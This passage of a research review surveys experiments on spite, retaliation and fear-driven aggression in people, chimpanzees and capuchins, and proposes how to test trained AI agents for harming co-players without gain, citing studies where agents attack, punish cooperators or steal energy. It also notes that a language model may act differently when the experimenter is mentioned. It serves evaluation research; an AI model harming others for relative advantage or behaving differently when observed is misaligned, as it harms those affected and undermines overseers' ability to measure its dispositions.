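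### How often people destroy money, and what changes the rate

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combines 95 studies, with 24,086 participants in 38 countries, in which people could reduce others' income without financial gain. It covers money burning and joy of destruction games, vendetta games, in which two players take turns stealing from each other at a cost, and group games in which people can punish those who punished them. The standard deviation in the table measures how much the rates vary between treatments.

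| Game | Opportunities on which people destroyed | Standard deviation | Share of the maximum destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money burning | 23% | 16 points | 16% |
| Joy of destruction | 34% | 19 points | 29% |
| Vendettas | 60% | 17 points | 51% |
| Group games with counter-punishment | 14% | 12 points | 6% |
| All games, including types not listed | 30% | 22 points | 20% |

Destruction rates in individual treatments ranged from zero to 88 per cent, so the rate in any particular experiment may be far from the overall 30 per cent. The joy-of-destruction games have a higher average rate than the money-burning games, even though they remove inequality as a motive. But the two groups of experiments differ in many other ways, so comparing their averages doesn't show what removing inequality does.

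To reduce such differences, Karakostas and colleagues ran a second analysis limited to 51 studies of these two games. People destroyed money less often when they had to pay to do so. The analysis recorded whether there was a price but not how high it was, so it can't show how destruction falls as the price rises. The rate of destruction was also about 9 percentage points lower when the procedure for earning money was fair. People destroyed more in games played once than in repeated games, and more online and in the field than in the laboratory. Published studies reported somewhat less destruction than unpublished ones, so a preference for publishing striking results is unlikely to have inflated the averages.

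In the pooled analysis, people destroyed less when other participants or the experimenters could see what they did, but being visible to the victim made no clear difference. This fits poorly with the experiments on cover, in which Abbink and his co-authors blocked the victim's view and found large effects both times. The pooled analysis may be missing the effect because the studies vary so much in other respects. A direct comparison, in which people play the same game with and without cover, is better evidence on this point than an average over very different games.

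Karakostas and colleagues also consider the objection that, when an experiment contains only one decision, people may destroy money because there is nothing else to do. They reply that this cannot explain differences between treatments, and that destruction persisted in an experiment that tried to control for it. Jeon and Mago's review gives the objection some support. It reports that destruction fell significantly when Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer gave participants another activity alongside the game. Destruction fell almost to zero when they described the money as the group's common property.

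The review also covers newer studies of stakes and groups. Masclet and Rebière found that people destroyed slightly less when the money was real than when it was imaginary, but responded to price and inequality in much the same way. Bauer and colleagues, with more than 10,000 participants from several populations, found that destruction rose from roughly 4 per cent to 13 per cent when people decided as part of a group. They attribute the increase to shared responsibility, because destruction fell again when members could see each other's choices or had to justify them.

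### Carrying the design over to AI agents

These experiments supply a set of controls, and an experimenter can build each of them into a game like the apple game.

Equal endowments are hard to maintain. Two agents may begin with 20 apples each, but the one that picks faster is soon ahead, and a later shot by the other could be an attempt to close the gap. The experimenter can make the totals equal again before each opportunity to fire. But the Rennes deciders burned most when both players had the same amount, so the experimenter should also test the agent when it is ahead and when it is behind.

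Anonymity kept the players from retaliating outside the laboratory or earning a reputation within it. The equivalent for an artificial agent is an unfamiliar co-player in every episode, no identifying marks, and no memory of earlier episodes. In a field experiment in Namibia that Jeon and Mago describe, 15.8 per cent of participants destroyed money when they had to tell the experimenter in person, compared with 29.8 per cent when their choices were hidden only from the other participants. Hiding choices from the experimenter matters less for a policy trained on apples alone, because it has never been rewarded for the experimenter's good opinion. A language model trained on people's ratings of its answers has, so mentioning the experimenter in the prompt could affect what it does.

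A deduction for each shot is simple to add, and the test should try a wide range of deductions. In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, many people still burned money at the highest price, 0.25, so the price at which they would stop is unknown. The software should also let scores fall below zero, because otherwise an agent with no apples loses nothing by shooting.

The environment could hide the agent's shots by sometimes removing players from the grid at random, so that a removed player can't tell whether it was hit. The experimenter can then compare how often the agent fires with and without this cover. More firing under cover would suggest that the agent had been holding back because others could respond. It wouldn't establish spite unless each shot also reduced the agent's own reward, since an indifferent agent might fire more too. Random removals also reduce the average damage a shot does,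 as random losses did in Abbink and Herrmann's game. Unless the experimenter compensates by keeping hit players off the grid for longer, adding cover changes both whether shots are hidden and how much damage they do.

Wording matters most for language models, whose instructions are text, but the Rennes comparison can also test an agent that reads no instructions. In one version, the agent gives up a point to press a switch that destroys five of the co-player's apples. In the other, the agent starts one point down and the co-player five apples down, and pressing the switch restores both. The two possible outcomes are the same in each version, but the harmful one requires a press in the first and no press in the second. An agent that merely tends to press switches would look harmful in the first version and kind in the second, while one that aims to make the co-player lose apples would choose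 the harmful outcome in both.

### What people bring to the laboratory and agents do not

The analogy fails because the behaviour can have different origins. The Tilburg students arrived with whatever attitudes they had towards strangers, and nobody had trained them beforehand by paying them to destroy other people's earnings. A trained agent may have fired its beam many thousands of times in games where firing led to more apples. If it keeps firing when there is no gain, it may be repeating what it was rewarded for, without any preference about the co-player.

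The students also knew from the instructions that destroying money brought them nothing. An agent that learns only from reward can't use instructions and must find this out by playing. If it is still learning, playing the neutral variant changes the behaviour the experimenter set out to measure. If its learning is off, it may never register that anything has changed. Zizzo and Oswald's players could try out numbers on their screens for ten minutes before deciding, which improved their understanding without rewarding either choice, but a reinforcement-learning agent has no obvious equivalent of that practice.

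Sample sizes also mean different things for people and AI agents. The 159 deciders in Rennes were separate people whose choices could vary independently, whereas 159 episodes with one trained agent are repeated observations of a single individual. A second training run with a different random start might produce an agent that behaves differently. For all these reasons, the rates found in people, whether 8.5 or 39.4 per cent, do not indicate how often an AI agent would harm others in an equivalent game.

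People's willingness to harm others for no gain may also depend on their past experience. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann with herders in southern Namibia from culturally similar areas with different amounts of pasture. In the areas with less pasture, 40 per cent paid to destroy another herder's money, compared with 23.3 per cent in the areas with more. Prediger and his colleagues attribute the difference to long exposure to scarcity and competition, but they could not assign herders to good or bad land, so they had to assume the areas were otherwise alike. With artificial agents, an experimenter can train copies of the same network in environments with plentiful or scarce resources, then give them the same opportunity to harm others for no gain.

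## Experiments that also remove fear, grievance and inequality

Even when players gain nothing by destroying another player's money, reciprocity or inequality aversion can still lead them to do it, and an experimenter who overlooks these motives will count their effects as spite.

Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, measured how common each motive is. They had 300 Czech and Slovak undergraduates make three versions of the same decision. In each version, participants could destroy 30 crowns of their partner's money at no cost to themselves. A student could earn about that much in 15 minutes.

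The simultaneous choice was an ordinary money-burning game. Two players, each with 60 crowns, decided whether to burn, without knowing what the other would do. Each then estimated how likely the partner was to have burned, and could earn extra money for an accurate estimate.

For the conditional choice, each student got a new partner and another 60 crowns. Students said whether they would burn if this partner had burned in the simultaneous game, and whether they would burn if the partner had not. Economists call this the strategy method, which records how a person would respond to either act, although the partner has done only one.

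In the last choice, the student had 30 crowns and could burn half of the 60 belonging to a passive partner in another session. Nobody learned any results until the end, so students could not carry a grudge from one part to the next.

### How the choices identify a motive

Two of these situations involve the same amounts of money. The student has 30 crowns and the partner has 60, both when the partner has burned and when the partner is inactive. Burning makes their amounts equal in either case, but it is retaliation only in the conditional choice.

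Staněk and colleagues describe an inequality-averse student with a standard formula:

utility = own money − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

Here α and β are positive numbers that measure how much the student minds having less than the partner (α) and having more (β). If the partner has burned, sparing the partner gives the student 30 − 30α and burning gives 30, so the student burns. If the partner has not burned, sparing gives 60 and burning gives 60 − 30β, so the student spares. With the inactive partner, the student faces the same sums as with a partner who has burned, so the student also burns.

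For a reciprocal student, the formula is different:

utility = own money + θ × (own kindness) × (partner's kindness)

A person's kindness is the amount they leave the other, minus the average of the amounts they could have left. Sparing leaves 60 crowns and burning leaves 30, so sparing has a kindness of +15 and burning −15. The product is positive when the two acts match, so for any positive θ the student burns a partner who burns and spares one who spares. An inactive partner is neither kind nor unkind, so the second term is zero and the student has no reason to burn.

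A spiteful student should choose to burn in every case, and one who wishes others well should never do so. The table shows the expected pattern for each type and the share of students who fitted it.

| Type | Partner burned | Partner did not burn | Richer, inactive partner | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Spares | Spares | Spares | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | Burns | Spares | Spares | 45% |
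| Inequality-averse | Burns | Spares | Burns | 6% |
| Spiteful | Burns | Burns | Burns | 1.7% |
| Inconsistent | Any other pattern | | | 2% |

Only five students were spiteful by this measure, but 26 burned in the simultaneous game. Those 26 were the five spiteful students, 15 reciprocal students, two inequality-averse students and four whose answers were inconsistent. If researchers had run only that game and attributed all the burning to spite, they would have overestimated the number of spiteful students about fivefold.

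The simultaneous game also failed to reveal most of the reciprocal students. Of the 135, 120 burned nothing, presumably because they expected their partners not to burn anything either. By the kindness formula, a reciprocal student should burn only if they think their partner is more likely than not to burn. Among the students who would follow their partner's lead, each extra percentage point of expected burning went with a rise of about half a point in their own chance of burning.

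For these students the game has two stable outcomes. If both expect peace, neither wants to burn, and if both expect burning, both want to burn. Staněk and colleagues conclude from this that lowering people's expectation of harm should reduce burning by reciprocal players but might not reduce burning by spiteful ones.

### How far to trust the 1.7 per cent

Burning was free, so even very slight ill will should have led a student to burn, as long as it outweighed any reluctance about the act itself. This makes the low figure more striking. But because the students never had to pay, the experiment doesn't show how much any of the five would have given up to harm someone. The researchers had tried charging 20 people a fee of one-fifth of the amount burned, but dropped it because free burning produced more varied choices.

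Free burning also gives a selfish student no reason to choose either way. Staněk and colleagues expected such students to give inconsistent answers, but only six students did. The conditional and inactive-partner choices allow eight patterns, four of which fit no type, so at least half of the students choosing at random should have come out as inconsistent. Few students can therefore have been choosing at random. But a selfish student who left the money alone whenever nothing was at stake would have been classed as nice, so the 45.3 per cent probably includes some indifference as well as goodwill.

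The spiteful group includes students who wanted to finish ahead. Burning improved a student's standing in every part, and Staněk and colleagues did not try to separate the wish to beat someone from the wish to hurt them. The five scored lower than the others on an empathy questionnaire. This is some evidence that they differed in more than their choices in the game, but five people is a very small sample.

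The strategy method may also have inflated the reciprocal group, because asking people what they would do if their partner burned their money, and then if their partner didn't, more or less invites two different answers. This matters less for the estimate of spite, which depends on who would burn the money of a partner who didn't burn theirs.

The experiment in Rennes is a bigger reason for caution. Deciders there paid to destroy a victim's money in about a quarter of decisions. Neither fear nor envy explains this, because the victims couldn't destroy any money themselves and deciders did it most often when both players had the same amount. The Rennes deciders faced many such choices, which may have tempted them to destroy money occasionally, whereas the Czech and Slovak students made only a few and had played an unrelated game beforehand. Both groups were students, and neither rate is a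 reliable estimate for people in general.

Staněk and colleagues also tested whether burning increases when it can be mistaken for bad luck. Some students played a hidden version of the simultaneous game, in which each had a one-in-three chance of ending up with only 30 crowns whatever their partner did. A similar change had more than doubled burning in Abbink and Herrmann's game. Staněk and colleagues had a 93 per cent chance of detecting an effect that large, but found no significant difference.

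Staněk and colleagues take this as a first hint that something other than spite was behind the burning. The hint is weak because the group had so few spiteful members that hiding their actions could bring out little spite. The new game also made burning free, unlike the old one. But direct comparisons of hidden and open games now disagree, so hiding an AI agent's shots from its co-players is not a reliable way to reveal spite.

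### Fear of being struck first

In a simultaneous money-burning game, burning your partner's money does nothing to protect your own, so it can only be revenge for something you expect your partner to do. But in many AI environments, disabling a rival also stops it from attacking.

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) presents a game in which two strangers each receive 1,500 yen and see a button on their screens for 60 seconds. If neither presses it, both keep all their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, disables the other's button and leaves the other with 500 yen. The attacker gets none of the 1,000 yen the other loses.

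Half of the players pressed the button. In another condition, only one player had a working button and so had nothing to fear, and one person out of 26 pressed it. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) interprets the difference as evidence that fear drives most attacks and spite very few.

In her thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic describes staying passive as the choice that maximises a player's benefit. That is true only for a player who trusts the other to stay passive too. Let q be the probability that the other player presses, and suppose that when both press, each is equally likely to be first. Staying passive then earns 1,500 − 1,000q on average and pressing earns 1,400 − 450q, so pressing is better once q is above about 18 per cent.

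When half of the players pressed, attacking earned an average of 1,175 yen and waiting earned 1,000. Attacking was therefore more profitable, even though attackers received none of the victim's money. In the apple game, an agent that valued only its own apples might likewise fire first, even when apples were plentiful, to avoid losing 25 steps of picking.

The condition with one working button removes this gain. The player pays 100 yen to destroy 1,000, so in the simple model of spite anyone with a weight above 0.1 should press. Levine's theory implies that at least 20 per cent of people would do so. If exactly 20 per cent would, a sample of 26 would contain at most one attacker only about 2 per cent of the time. The result therefore counts against Levine's theory, while the Rennes result supports it. The price of harming can't explain the disagreement, because destruction was twice as expensive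 in Rennes.

Some players may have held off from attacking a disarmed player because they thought it worse to attack someone who can't hit back, not because they were less afraid. The fall from half of the players to one in 26 could therefore overstate how many of the original attacks were due to fear. In an experiment by Jauernig and Uhl, which Staněk and colleagues describe, players could commit themselves not to burn their partner's money, and those who did had their own money burned less often. Here too, the partners may have felt safer, or they may have wanted to reward a friendly gesture.

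Mifune and colleagues repeated the two-button game with 176 students at Hokkaido University, this time with smaller sums. Each player had 1,000 yen, and an attack took 500 from the victim. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent". The experimenters also sorted the students into two groups by their preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, to test whether people would attack outsiders more often. The attack rate was the same, 19.3 per cent, against members of either group.

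With these sums, pressing earns more than waiting only if the other player is more than 33 per cent likely to press. At the actual rate of pressing, attackers could expect about 861 yen and those who waited about 904, so a player who cared only about money and judged the danger correctly would have waited. Attackers reported more worry that their partner would press first, averaging 5.47 on a seven-point scale against 3.72 for the others. The lower attack rate is also consistent with fear, since there was less to lose, but the comparison is between two separate experiments.

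This experiment had no one-button condition, so the evidence on spite comes from a questionnaire. Of the 34 attackers, 17 said they would be happier if neither player attacked than if their own attack succeeded, 12 said they would be equally satisfied with either outcome, and five preferred the successful attack. Mifune and colleagues count only those five as spiteful. These answers are weaker evidence than the behaviour of players facing a disarmed partner, because people who have just taken money from a stranger have a reason to say they would have preferred peace, and the 12 who were equally satisfied are hard to classify.

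### Chimpanzees and the collapsing table

Unlike people, animals can't say that they were afraid or felt cheated, so an experimenter has to infer their motive from how their behaviour changes between conditions, as with a trained agent. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) did this with captive chimpanzees in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*. The Los Angeles Times article *In some ways, chimps found to behave better than humans* describes the set-up. Two chimpanzees sat in facing cages with food on a wheeled table between them. One could use a rope to pull the table to its side, and the other could pull a rope that collapsed the table and spilled the food where neither could reach it.

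Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed* gives the rate after a theft, and Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment* gives the rates when the food was merely out of reach.

| Situation of the chimpanzee with the collapsing rope | How often it collapsed the table |
|---|---|
| It was eating the food itself | Almost never |
| The food was out of reach and nobody was eating | About 30% |
| The food was out of reach and another chimpanzee was eating | About 30% |
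| Another chimpanzee had pulled the food away from it | 50% |

A chimpanzee that was eating would have lost its own meal by pulling the rope, so self-interest predicts its restraint. Once the food was out of reach, it lost nothing by collapsing the table, and it pulled the rope nearly a third of the time. The rate was about the same when no animal was eating, so the chimpanzees were not pulling out of spite to make another animal lose its food. They may have pulled out of frustration or because the rope appealed to them.

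Theft raised the rate well above that baseline. In another condition, a person took the food from one chimpanzee and gave it to the other. This left both animals with the same food as after a theft, but according to the Los Angeles Times, the one that lost its food did not retaliate. As with the inactive partner in the experiment by Staněk and colleagues, the distribution stays the same and only the partner's responsibility for it changes.

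Chimpanzees apparently punish a thief only when they have a personal grievance. National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged* reports a later experiment by Riedl in which a chimpanzee watched a thief steal food from somebody else and could then send the thief's food out of reach. The watchers were no more likely to do this after a theft than after an experimenter had taken the food.

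Capuchin monkeys behaved differently in a similar experiment at Yale. *Monkeys express spite toward those who have more* (Hathaway, 2016) reports that they would collapse a partner's table even when the partner just had more food. According to the Yale Daily News, they did so equally often whether the partner had pulled the food over or the experimenter had moved it. One of the researchers called this spiteful, but inequality aversion predicts that harm will become more frequent when the victim is better off. If the experimenters had tested capuchins only with a richer partner, they could not have distinguished spite from inequality aversion.

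Later work with chimpanzees shows that an experimenter can easily misread an action by testing it for only one effect. In *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, chimpanzees performed a simple action just as often when it kept another chimpanzee from food as when it let the other get at the food. The researchers concluded that the chimpanzees understood what the action did but were indifferent to how it affected others. They might have reported kindness if they had tested only the helpful version, or spite if they had tested only the harmful one. An earlier study by Jensen, which the Max Planck Society describes in *In spite of ourselves* (2006), reached a similar result with a rope that delivered food either to another chimpanzee or to an empty room.

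### A harmless victim for AI agents

These experiments suggest that a test for spite in an AI agent needs a victim that can't harm the agent, has never harmed it and is no richer than the agent. The agent must also be able to know all this.

In the apple game, the victim would be an unarmed stranger in its own walled orchard, with no more apples than the agent, and the agent would lose a little with each shot. The agent could still shoot to improve its payoff relative to the victim's.

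The hardest part is probably making sure the agent knows that a co-player is harmless. A policy trained only among armed agents has never met a harmless one, and may treat a co-player without a beam as a threat. It would then shoot out of fear, or whatever habit takes the place of fear in a neural network, even though the experimenter had removed the danger. The experimenter could give harmless co-players a distinctive colour and let the agent meet both kinds before the test. The agent's movements should show whether it has learned the difference. An agent that dodges out of the line of armed co-players but walks freely in front of unarmed ones has some grasp of which can hurt it. This check doesn't depend on whether the agent fires, which is the behaviour being tested.

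For a language model, the experimenter can state in the prompt that the other player cannot attack, then ask the model what the other player can do. A correct answer shows that the model has this information, but not that it used the information when choosing.

The chimpanzee experiment adds a control condition in which there is no victim. If an agent fires at an empty orchard as often as at an occupied one, its shots aren't evidence that it wants anyone to lose apples.

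After measuring how often the agent fires at a harmless victim, the experimenter can restore one condition at a time to see what else makes the agent fire. Giving the victim a beam it never uses tests for fear. Letting the victim fire once and then taking its beam away tests for retaliation, because the agent has a grievance but nothing more to fear. Giving the victim extra apples it did nothing to obtain tests for inequality aversion.

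Agents that spare a harmless victim may still be dangerous to one another. Nearly all of the reciprocal students would have passed a test that used only peaceful partners, but all of them were willing to burn the money of a partner who had burned money first. Two agents with that disposition could share a grid peacefully until one fired by accident, and then keep shooting at each other with nothing to gain.

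## Agents trained where harming pays more or less

An experimenter can train a new agent from scratch in each of several variants of an environment, changing how much the agent gains from harming others, and compare how often the agents do harm. This comparison shows which incentives produce harm in training, but because each agent is tested only in the variant it was trained in, it doesn't show what an agent that was trained to gain from harming would do once the gain was removed.

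### Scarce apples and long absences

The usual starting point is Gathering, a 2017 game in which agents collect apples and earn no points for hitting each other. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed player stayed out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps and measured how often they fired while both were on the grid. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed later, it nearly always rose.

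In these experiments, the software was still replacing a tenth of each agent's choices with random ones at the end of training. Because firing was one of eight actions, even an agent that never chose to fire would fire on about 1.25 per cent of steps.

Slower regrowth makes it more valuable to have the apples to oneself. A longer absence does too, but it also increases what an agent loses if its rival fires first. Leibo and colleagues measured the reward from aggression by matching agents trained in the harsher settings against agents trained in the milder ones. In most of the games that set individual gain against the common good, aggression earned more reward whatever the other player did. An aggressive agent secured the apples when its rival was peaceful, and when both were aggressive, each still got some time alone because they took turns removing each other. More firing under long absences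 could therefore come from greed or from something like the fear in the two-button game.

Those matches placed aggressive agents in games across the full range of scarcity and absence, including some where firing gained them little. Leibo and colleagues used the matches to calculate payoffs, not to test whether the agents kept firing.

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents. Those that gave more weight to future rewards fired more, as one would expect if a shot pays off in later apples. When apples were very plentiful, even these agents didn't learn to attack. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so an agent with a small network may leave a rival alone because it can't aim. An experimenter who finds little harm in a variant should check that the agent was able to do more harm.

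### A survival arena with different endings

*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) varied the scoring and the rule for ending a two-agent survival game. The agents moved around a walled room, where they could strike each other at close range and pick up items that restored health. They took damage outside a circular safe zone, which moved and eventually shrank to nothing. Fanti trained agents for 10 million steps under each set of rules.

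| Scoring | The episode ended when | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per step alive | Both agents were dead | Did not seek each other out, but almost always attacked within range |
| 1 point per step alive, −1 per step dead | One agent was left | Almost never killed |
| The same, plus 100 for a kill and −100 for dying | One agent was left | Rarely killed, though kills rose slowly |

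In the variant in the middle row, an agent that killed its opponent ended the episode and so stopped earning its point per step. Fanti ran this variant with and without boxes that agents could break. Without boxes, agents kept swinging their weapons at nothing but learned to almost stop when an opponent came within range, where an attack could end the episode. With boxes, they attacked only when a box was in range.

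Fanti thought the 100-point bonus for a kill was too small to encourage fighting, because an agent could earn more by staying alive. That is true of the total score in a long episode, but the learning algorithm discounted later rewards by 1 per cent per step. At that rate, a point per step forever is worth only 100 points now, so a risk-free kill would have been worth at least as much as living on. A fight with equal chances of gaining and losing 100 points would have averaged zero. Whether killing raised an agent's expected reward therefore depended on how dangerous it was, and the agents may have killed rarely because of the danger or because they had too little training.

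### Attacks without a clear incentive

The first row of the table is puzzling because agents attacked nearly every time they met, although Fanti saw no clear incentive to fight there. Kills stayed below one per episode but were well above those in the other one-on-one arenas.

Training may never have discouraged attacks in Fanti's arena because, unlike a shot in Gathering, an attack there didn't use up a step. An agent could run for a healing item and swing its weapon at the same time. Training makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected and less likely when it leads to less. If attacking makes no difference to reward, training doesn't consistently make it more or less likely.

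An agent may attack "almost always" even if attacking makes no difference to its expected reward, although choosing at random would give a rate of 50 per cent. Chance differences in reward during training move the rate up and down, and these movements shrink as the agent grows more certain of its choice, so a rate that drifts close to 100 per cent can easily stay there. The agents that swung at nothing in the costly variant show that useless attacks could survive training. Fanti doesn't report how often the agents in the first arena attacked with nobody in range. If they did so as often as they attacked each other, their attacks on each other would need no further explanation.

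The agents may also have gained something from attacking. A dead opponent uses no healing items and can't strike back. One blow did far more damage than a moment outside the safe zone, so an opponent that attacked on contact was a serious danger, and killing it first could prolong an agent's life. Fanti claims that aggression brought no significant advantage, but only "as long as the safe zone is big enough", and the zone always shrank. Kills increased early in training and then levelled off, possibly because the agents learned that killing helped. But they were also learning to stay inside the zone, which would have brought them together more often and could explain the increase by itself.

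A disposition to harm is the least supported explanation. These agents began training without any earlier habits, and none of their reward depended on the opponent's losses. An agent disposed to harm should also have gone slightly out of its way to attack. Fanti's agents pursued healing items they could see but didn't pursue opponents, so any disposition to harm was too weak to change their course.

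A small penalty for each swing should stop attacks that persist only because they carry no penalty. Separate healing items and unarmed opponents would remove most of the gain from attacking.

When Fanti divided four agents into two teams, they attacked opponents within range even under the middle row's scoring. Survivors still stopped earning reward once the other team was wiped out, but not after a single kill, and a team lost no reward when one of its members died. Fanti suggests that the shared reward, or chance, may have kept the agents from learning to spare each other. The one-on-one games suggest that the consequences of a kill were too remote for the agents in teams to learn, although the team games alone might give the impression that the agents would give up reward to do harm.

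This evidence is weak. The experiments were part of a master's thesis at Sapienza University of Rome, and the descriptions of who attacked whom come from watching the trained agents play. Training was a quarter as long as in Gathering, and Fanti notes that related work trained agents for far longer. He doesn't mention repeating the training, so another run under the first set of rules might have produced agents that left each other alone.

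### Changing what it costs to punish

Later studies have improved on both experiments by specifying how much reward an agent loses by harming another and by repeating the training. Most of them study punishment as a way to get agents to cooperate, so the harm they measure often has a purpose. The same action can also mean different things in different games. In one game in *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of environments for testing agents in social dilemmas, zapping another player settles a round and rewards both players according to their strategies, so counting zaps there wouldn't measure harm.

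*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) gives the clearest comparison of agents trained with different rewards for harming. Groups of five agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. After each round, agents in some groups could punish their own partner, in others a player from a game they weren't part of, and in others both. The target lost 3 points and the punisher lost 10. Under one scheme, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3. Under the other, it got 12 back, for a net gain of 2. Dasgupta and Musolesi trained each type of group 20 times, for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds.

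When punishing defectors earned agents 2 points, they learned to do it, and every type of group came to cooperate. When punishing lost them 3 points, they didn't learn to do it, and cooperation failed, even though justified punishment improved an agent's reputation, which agents in some groups could use to choose partners. Punishment did the same damage under both schemes, so the damage can't explain the difference.

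The result fits self-interest, but the test for spite is weak. An agent would give up 3 points to take away 3 only if its spite weight s were at least 1. The test would therefore miss a milder spite, such as s = 0.4. That spite would have shown up if harming had meant a net loss of only 1 point.

Punishing a cooperator was even worse for the punisher, which lost 10 points to take away 3 and got nothing in return. In groups where agents could punish only their own partners, they commonly punished cooperators for roughly the first 140 episodes, then shifted to punishing defectors. In groups where outsiders could punish, some punishment of cooperators remained at the end of training.

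Taken at face value, those last punishments would imply an s above 3, which is hard to believe. Random exploration explains much of the early harm, because about 89 per cent of choices were random at the start of training. It explains the remaining harm less well, because the groups that almost stopped punishing cooperators explored just as much. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so quickly in the other groups that agents met too few defectors to learn whom they would gain by punishing. As in Fanti's team games, agents kept doing harm that left them worse off because they had learned too little about its consequences.

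Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, tested a much wider range of values. In a game where agents could contribute to a common fund, they varied both the punisher's loss and the target's fine from 0 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1, making 225 combinations. With a fine of 0.3 or more, every agent contributed, however much the punisher lost. With a fine of 0.2, every agent contributed only when the punisher lost 0.4 or less.

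That grid resembles the one needed to estimate spite, but Tang and colleagues measured how often agents contributed, not how often they punished. Their agents also have a built-in rule that decides when to punish, based on how harmful the other agent's action seems and whether earlier punishments worked. The rule doesn't directly consider how much reward an agent loses by punishing. If an agent keeps punishing when it loses a lot of reward by doing so, it is following the rule, and its behavior isn't evidence of what it would have learned to do without it.

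### Rewards outside the game

Developers often add their own rewards to the game's, so an agent can gain from harming others even when its score shows no gain. Tang and colleagues compared their method with CNM, which gives agents extra reward for punishments that follow a group norm. They tested CNM in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins of two colours. When one agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Both CNM agents ended up punishing everything the other did, never learned to collect coins, and had very low scores.

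Each agent received extra reward for punishing, so by the measure used in training, the game was a variant in which harming brought a gain. Someone who saw only those scores would think the two agents were ruining each other for nothing.

In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) used Harvest, an apple game in which an agent loses 1 point for firing and 50 for being hit. In one set of runs, each agent's training reward was its own points plus those of every agent it was linked to in a network. They trained groups of five for 100 million steps and repeated each set-up with five random starts.

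One network was a wheel, in which a central agent was linked to all the others. This agent fired least at first and most in the middle of training. By the end, it averaged 16.6 on the researchers' measure of firing, compared with 2.8 to 13.5 for the other four. In most of the networks, the best-connected agents also collected the fewest apples.

Gao and Ventresca conclude that the central agent in Harvest was punishing agents that stripped the apple patches, to protect the supply for the group. Its reward rose when the others did well. An observer who knew only the rules of the game might call its behavior spite, because it accepted a loss to impose large losses on others and ended up worse off itself.

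That interpretation is plausible, but it requires hits to save the group many apples. The central agent shared in everyone's losses, so by the researchers' formula a hit would lower its training reward by 51 points, 1 for the shot and 50 for the victim's loss. A hit therefore raised its training reward overall only if it saved the group more than 51 points in apples. Without the shared rewards, an average agent earned only about 48 points in an episode. Shots that missed but scared others off would have lowered the reward much less. One could test the interpretation by letting apples grow back no matter how many the agents took. An agent that fired only to protect the supply should then learn to stop.

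The same study has a case where firing looks selfish. In a star-shaped network, the outer agents were linked to the central agent but not to one another. In three of five runs, the central agent never learned to punish, and the outer agents fired at one another indiscriminately as they competed for apples. Gao and Ventresca count firing by central agents as cooperation and firing by outer agents as defection, although both took the same action and incurred the same penalty for it.

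### Stealing among evolving programs

A newer experiment varied the gain from harming over a wide range and did count the agents that harmed, although these agents evolved instead of learning from rewards. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) filled a simulated world with 16,384 short computer programs made of random bytes. The programs met in pairs and could reproduce by writing their own code over their partner's. Every instruction used one unit of energy. One instruction, STEAL, took energy from the partner and gave part of it to the program that ran the instruction. The rest was lost.

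Jha and colleagues tried four levels of efficiency, from 25 to 95 per cent, and six amounts drained, from 4 units to 64. They ran each combination ten times and measured what share of the programs were stealers.

| Energy drained per theft | Average share of stealers |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11.1% |
| 8 | 16.8% |
| 16 | 31.3% |
| 24 | 7.5% |
| 32 | 22.6% |
| 64 | 30.0% |

The share of stealers was only weakly correlated with the energy a thief received (r = 0.14), which accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation between runs. Efficiency also made little difference, with the average share ranging from 16.9 to 21.3 per cent across its four levels.

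At the lowest setting, a thief recovered 25 per cent of 4 units, or one unit. The instruction used the same amount, so this variant was neutral in energy. But a program's speed depended on its share of the pair's total energy, so draining the partner still made the thief relatively faster and could help it copy itself first. Harming could therefore improve the thief's position without any direct gain, as it can in a ranked tournament.

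Persistent stealing in this world isn't evidence of spite. The programs weren't trained to maximise energy, and code persisted if it got copied. A STEAL instruction could spread because it was part of a program that copied itself well for other reasons. The figures also leave out much of the harm, since programs that never stole still reproduced by overwriting their partners. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their cooperative programs are not harmless in general.

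In a simpler model, they showed that harm can succeed or fail under the same payoffs. Each player always cooperated or always defected. Two cooperators gained 2 units of energy each, and two defectors lost 0.5 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector gained 3.5 and the cooperator lost 2. Defectors took over when energy after the encounter decided which player was copied, because what they had just taken helped them reproduce. Cooperators took over when energy before the encounter decided it, because a theft came too late to affect that round of copying and defectors grew poorer as they met one another.

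## Testing a trained agent after the gain is removed

The experiments so far measured each agent in the environment it was trained in. To test whether an agent keeps harming others after the gain is removed, an experimenter can train it in a variant where harm increases its reward, switch off its learning, and then run it in two other variants, one where harm doesn't affect its reward and one where harm reduces it. Switching off learning freezes the agent's policy, which means it still reacts to what it observes, but rewards no longer change how it reacts.

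No published experiment seems to have removed the gain after training and then measured whether the agent still harms others. Leibo and colleagues came closest when they matched aggressive agents against milder ones to calculate payoffs. They already had a way to count shots, so repeating those matches and counting the shots would be an easy first step.

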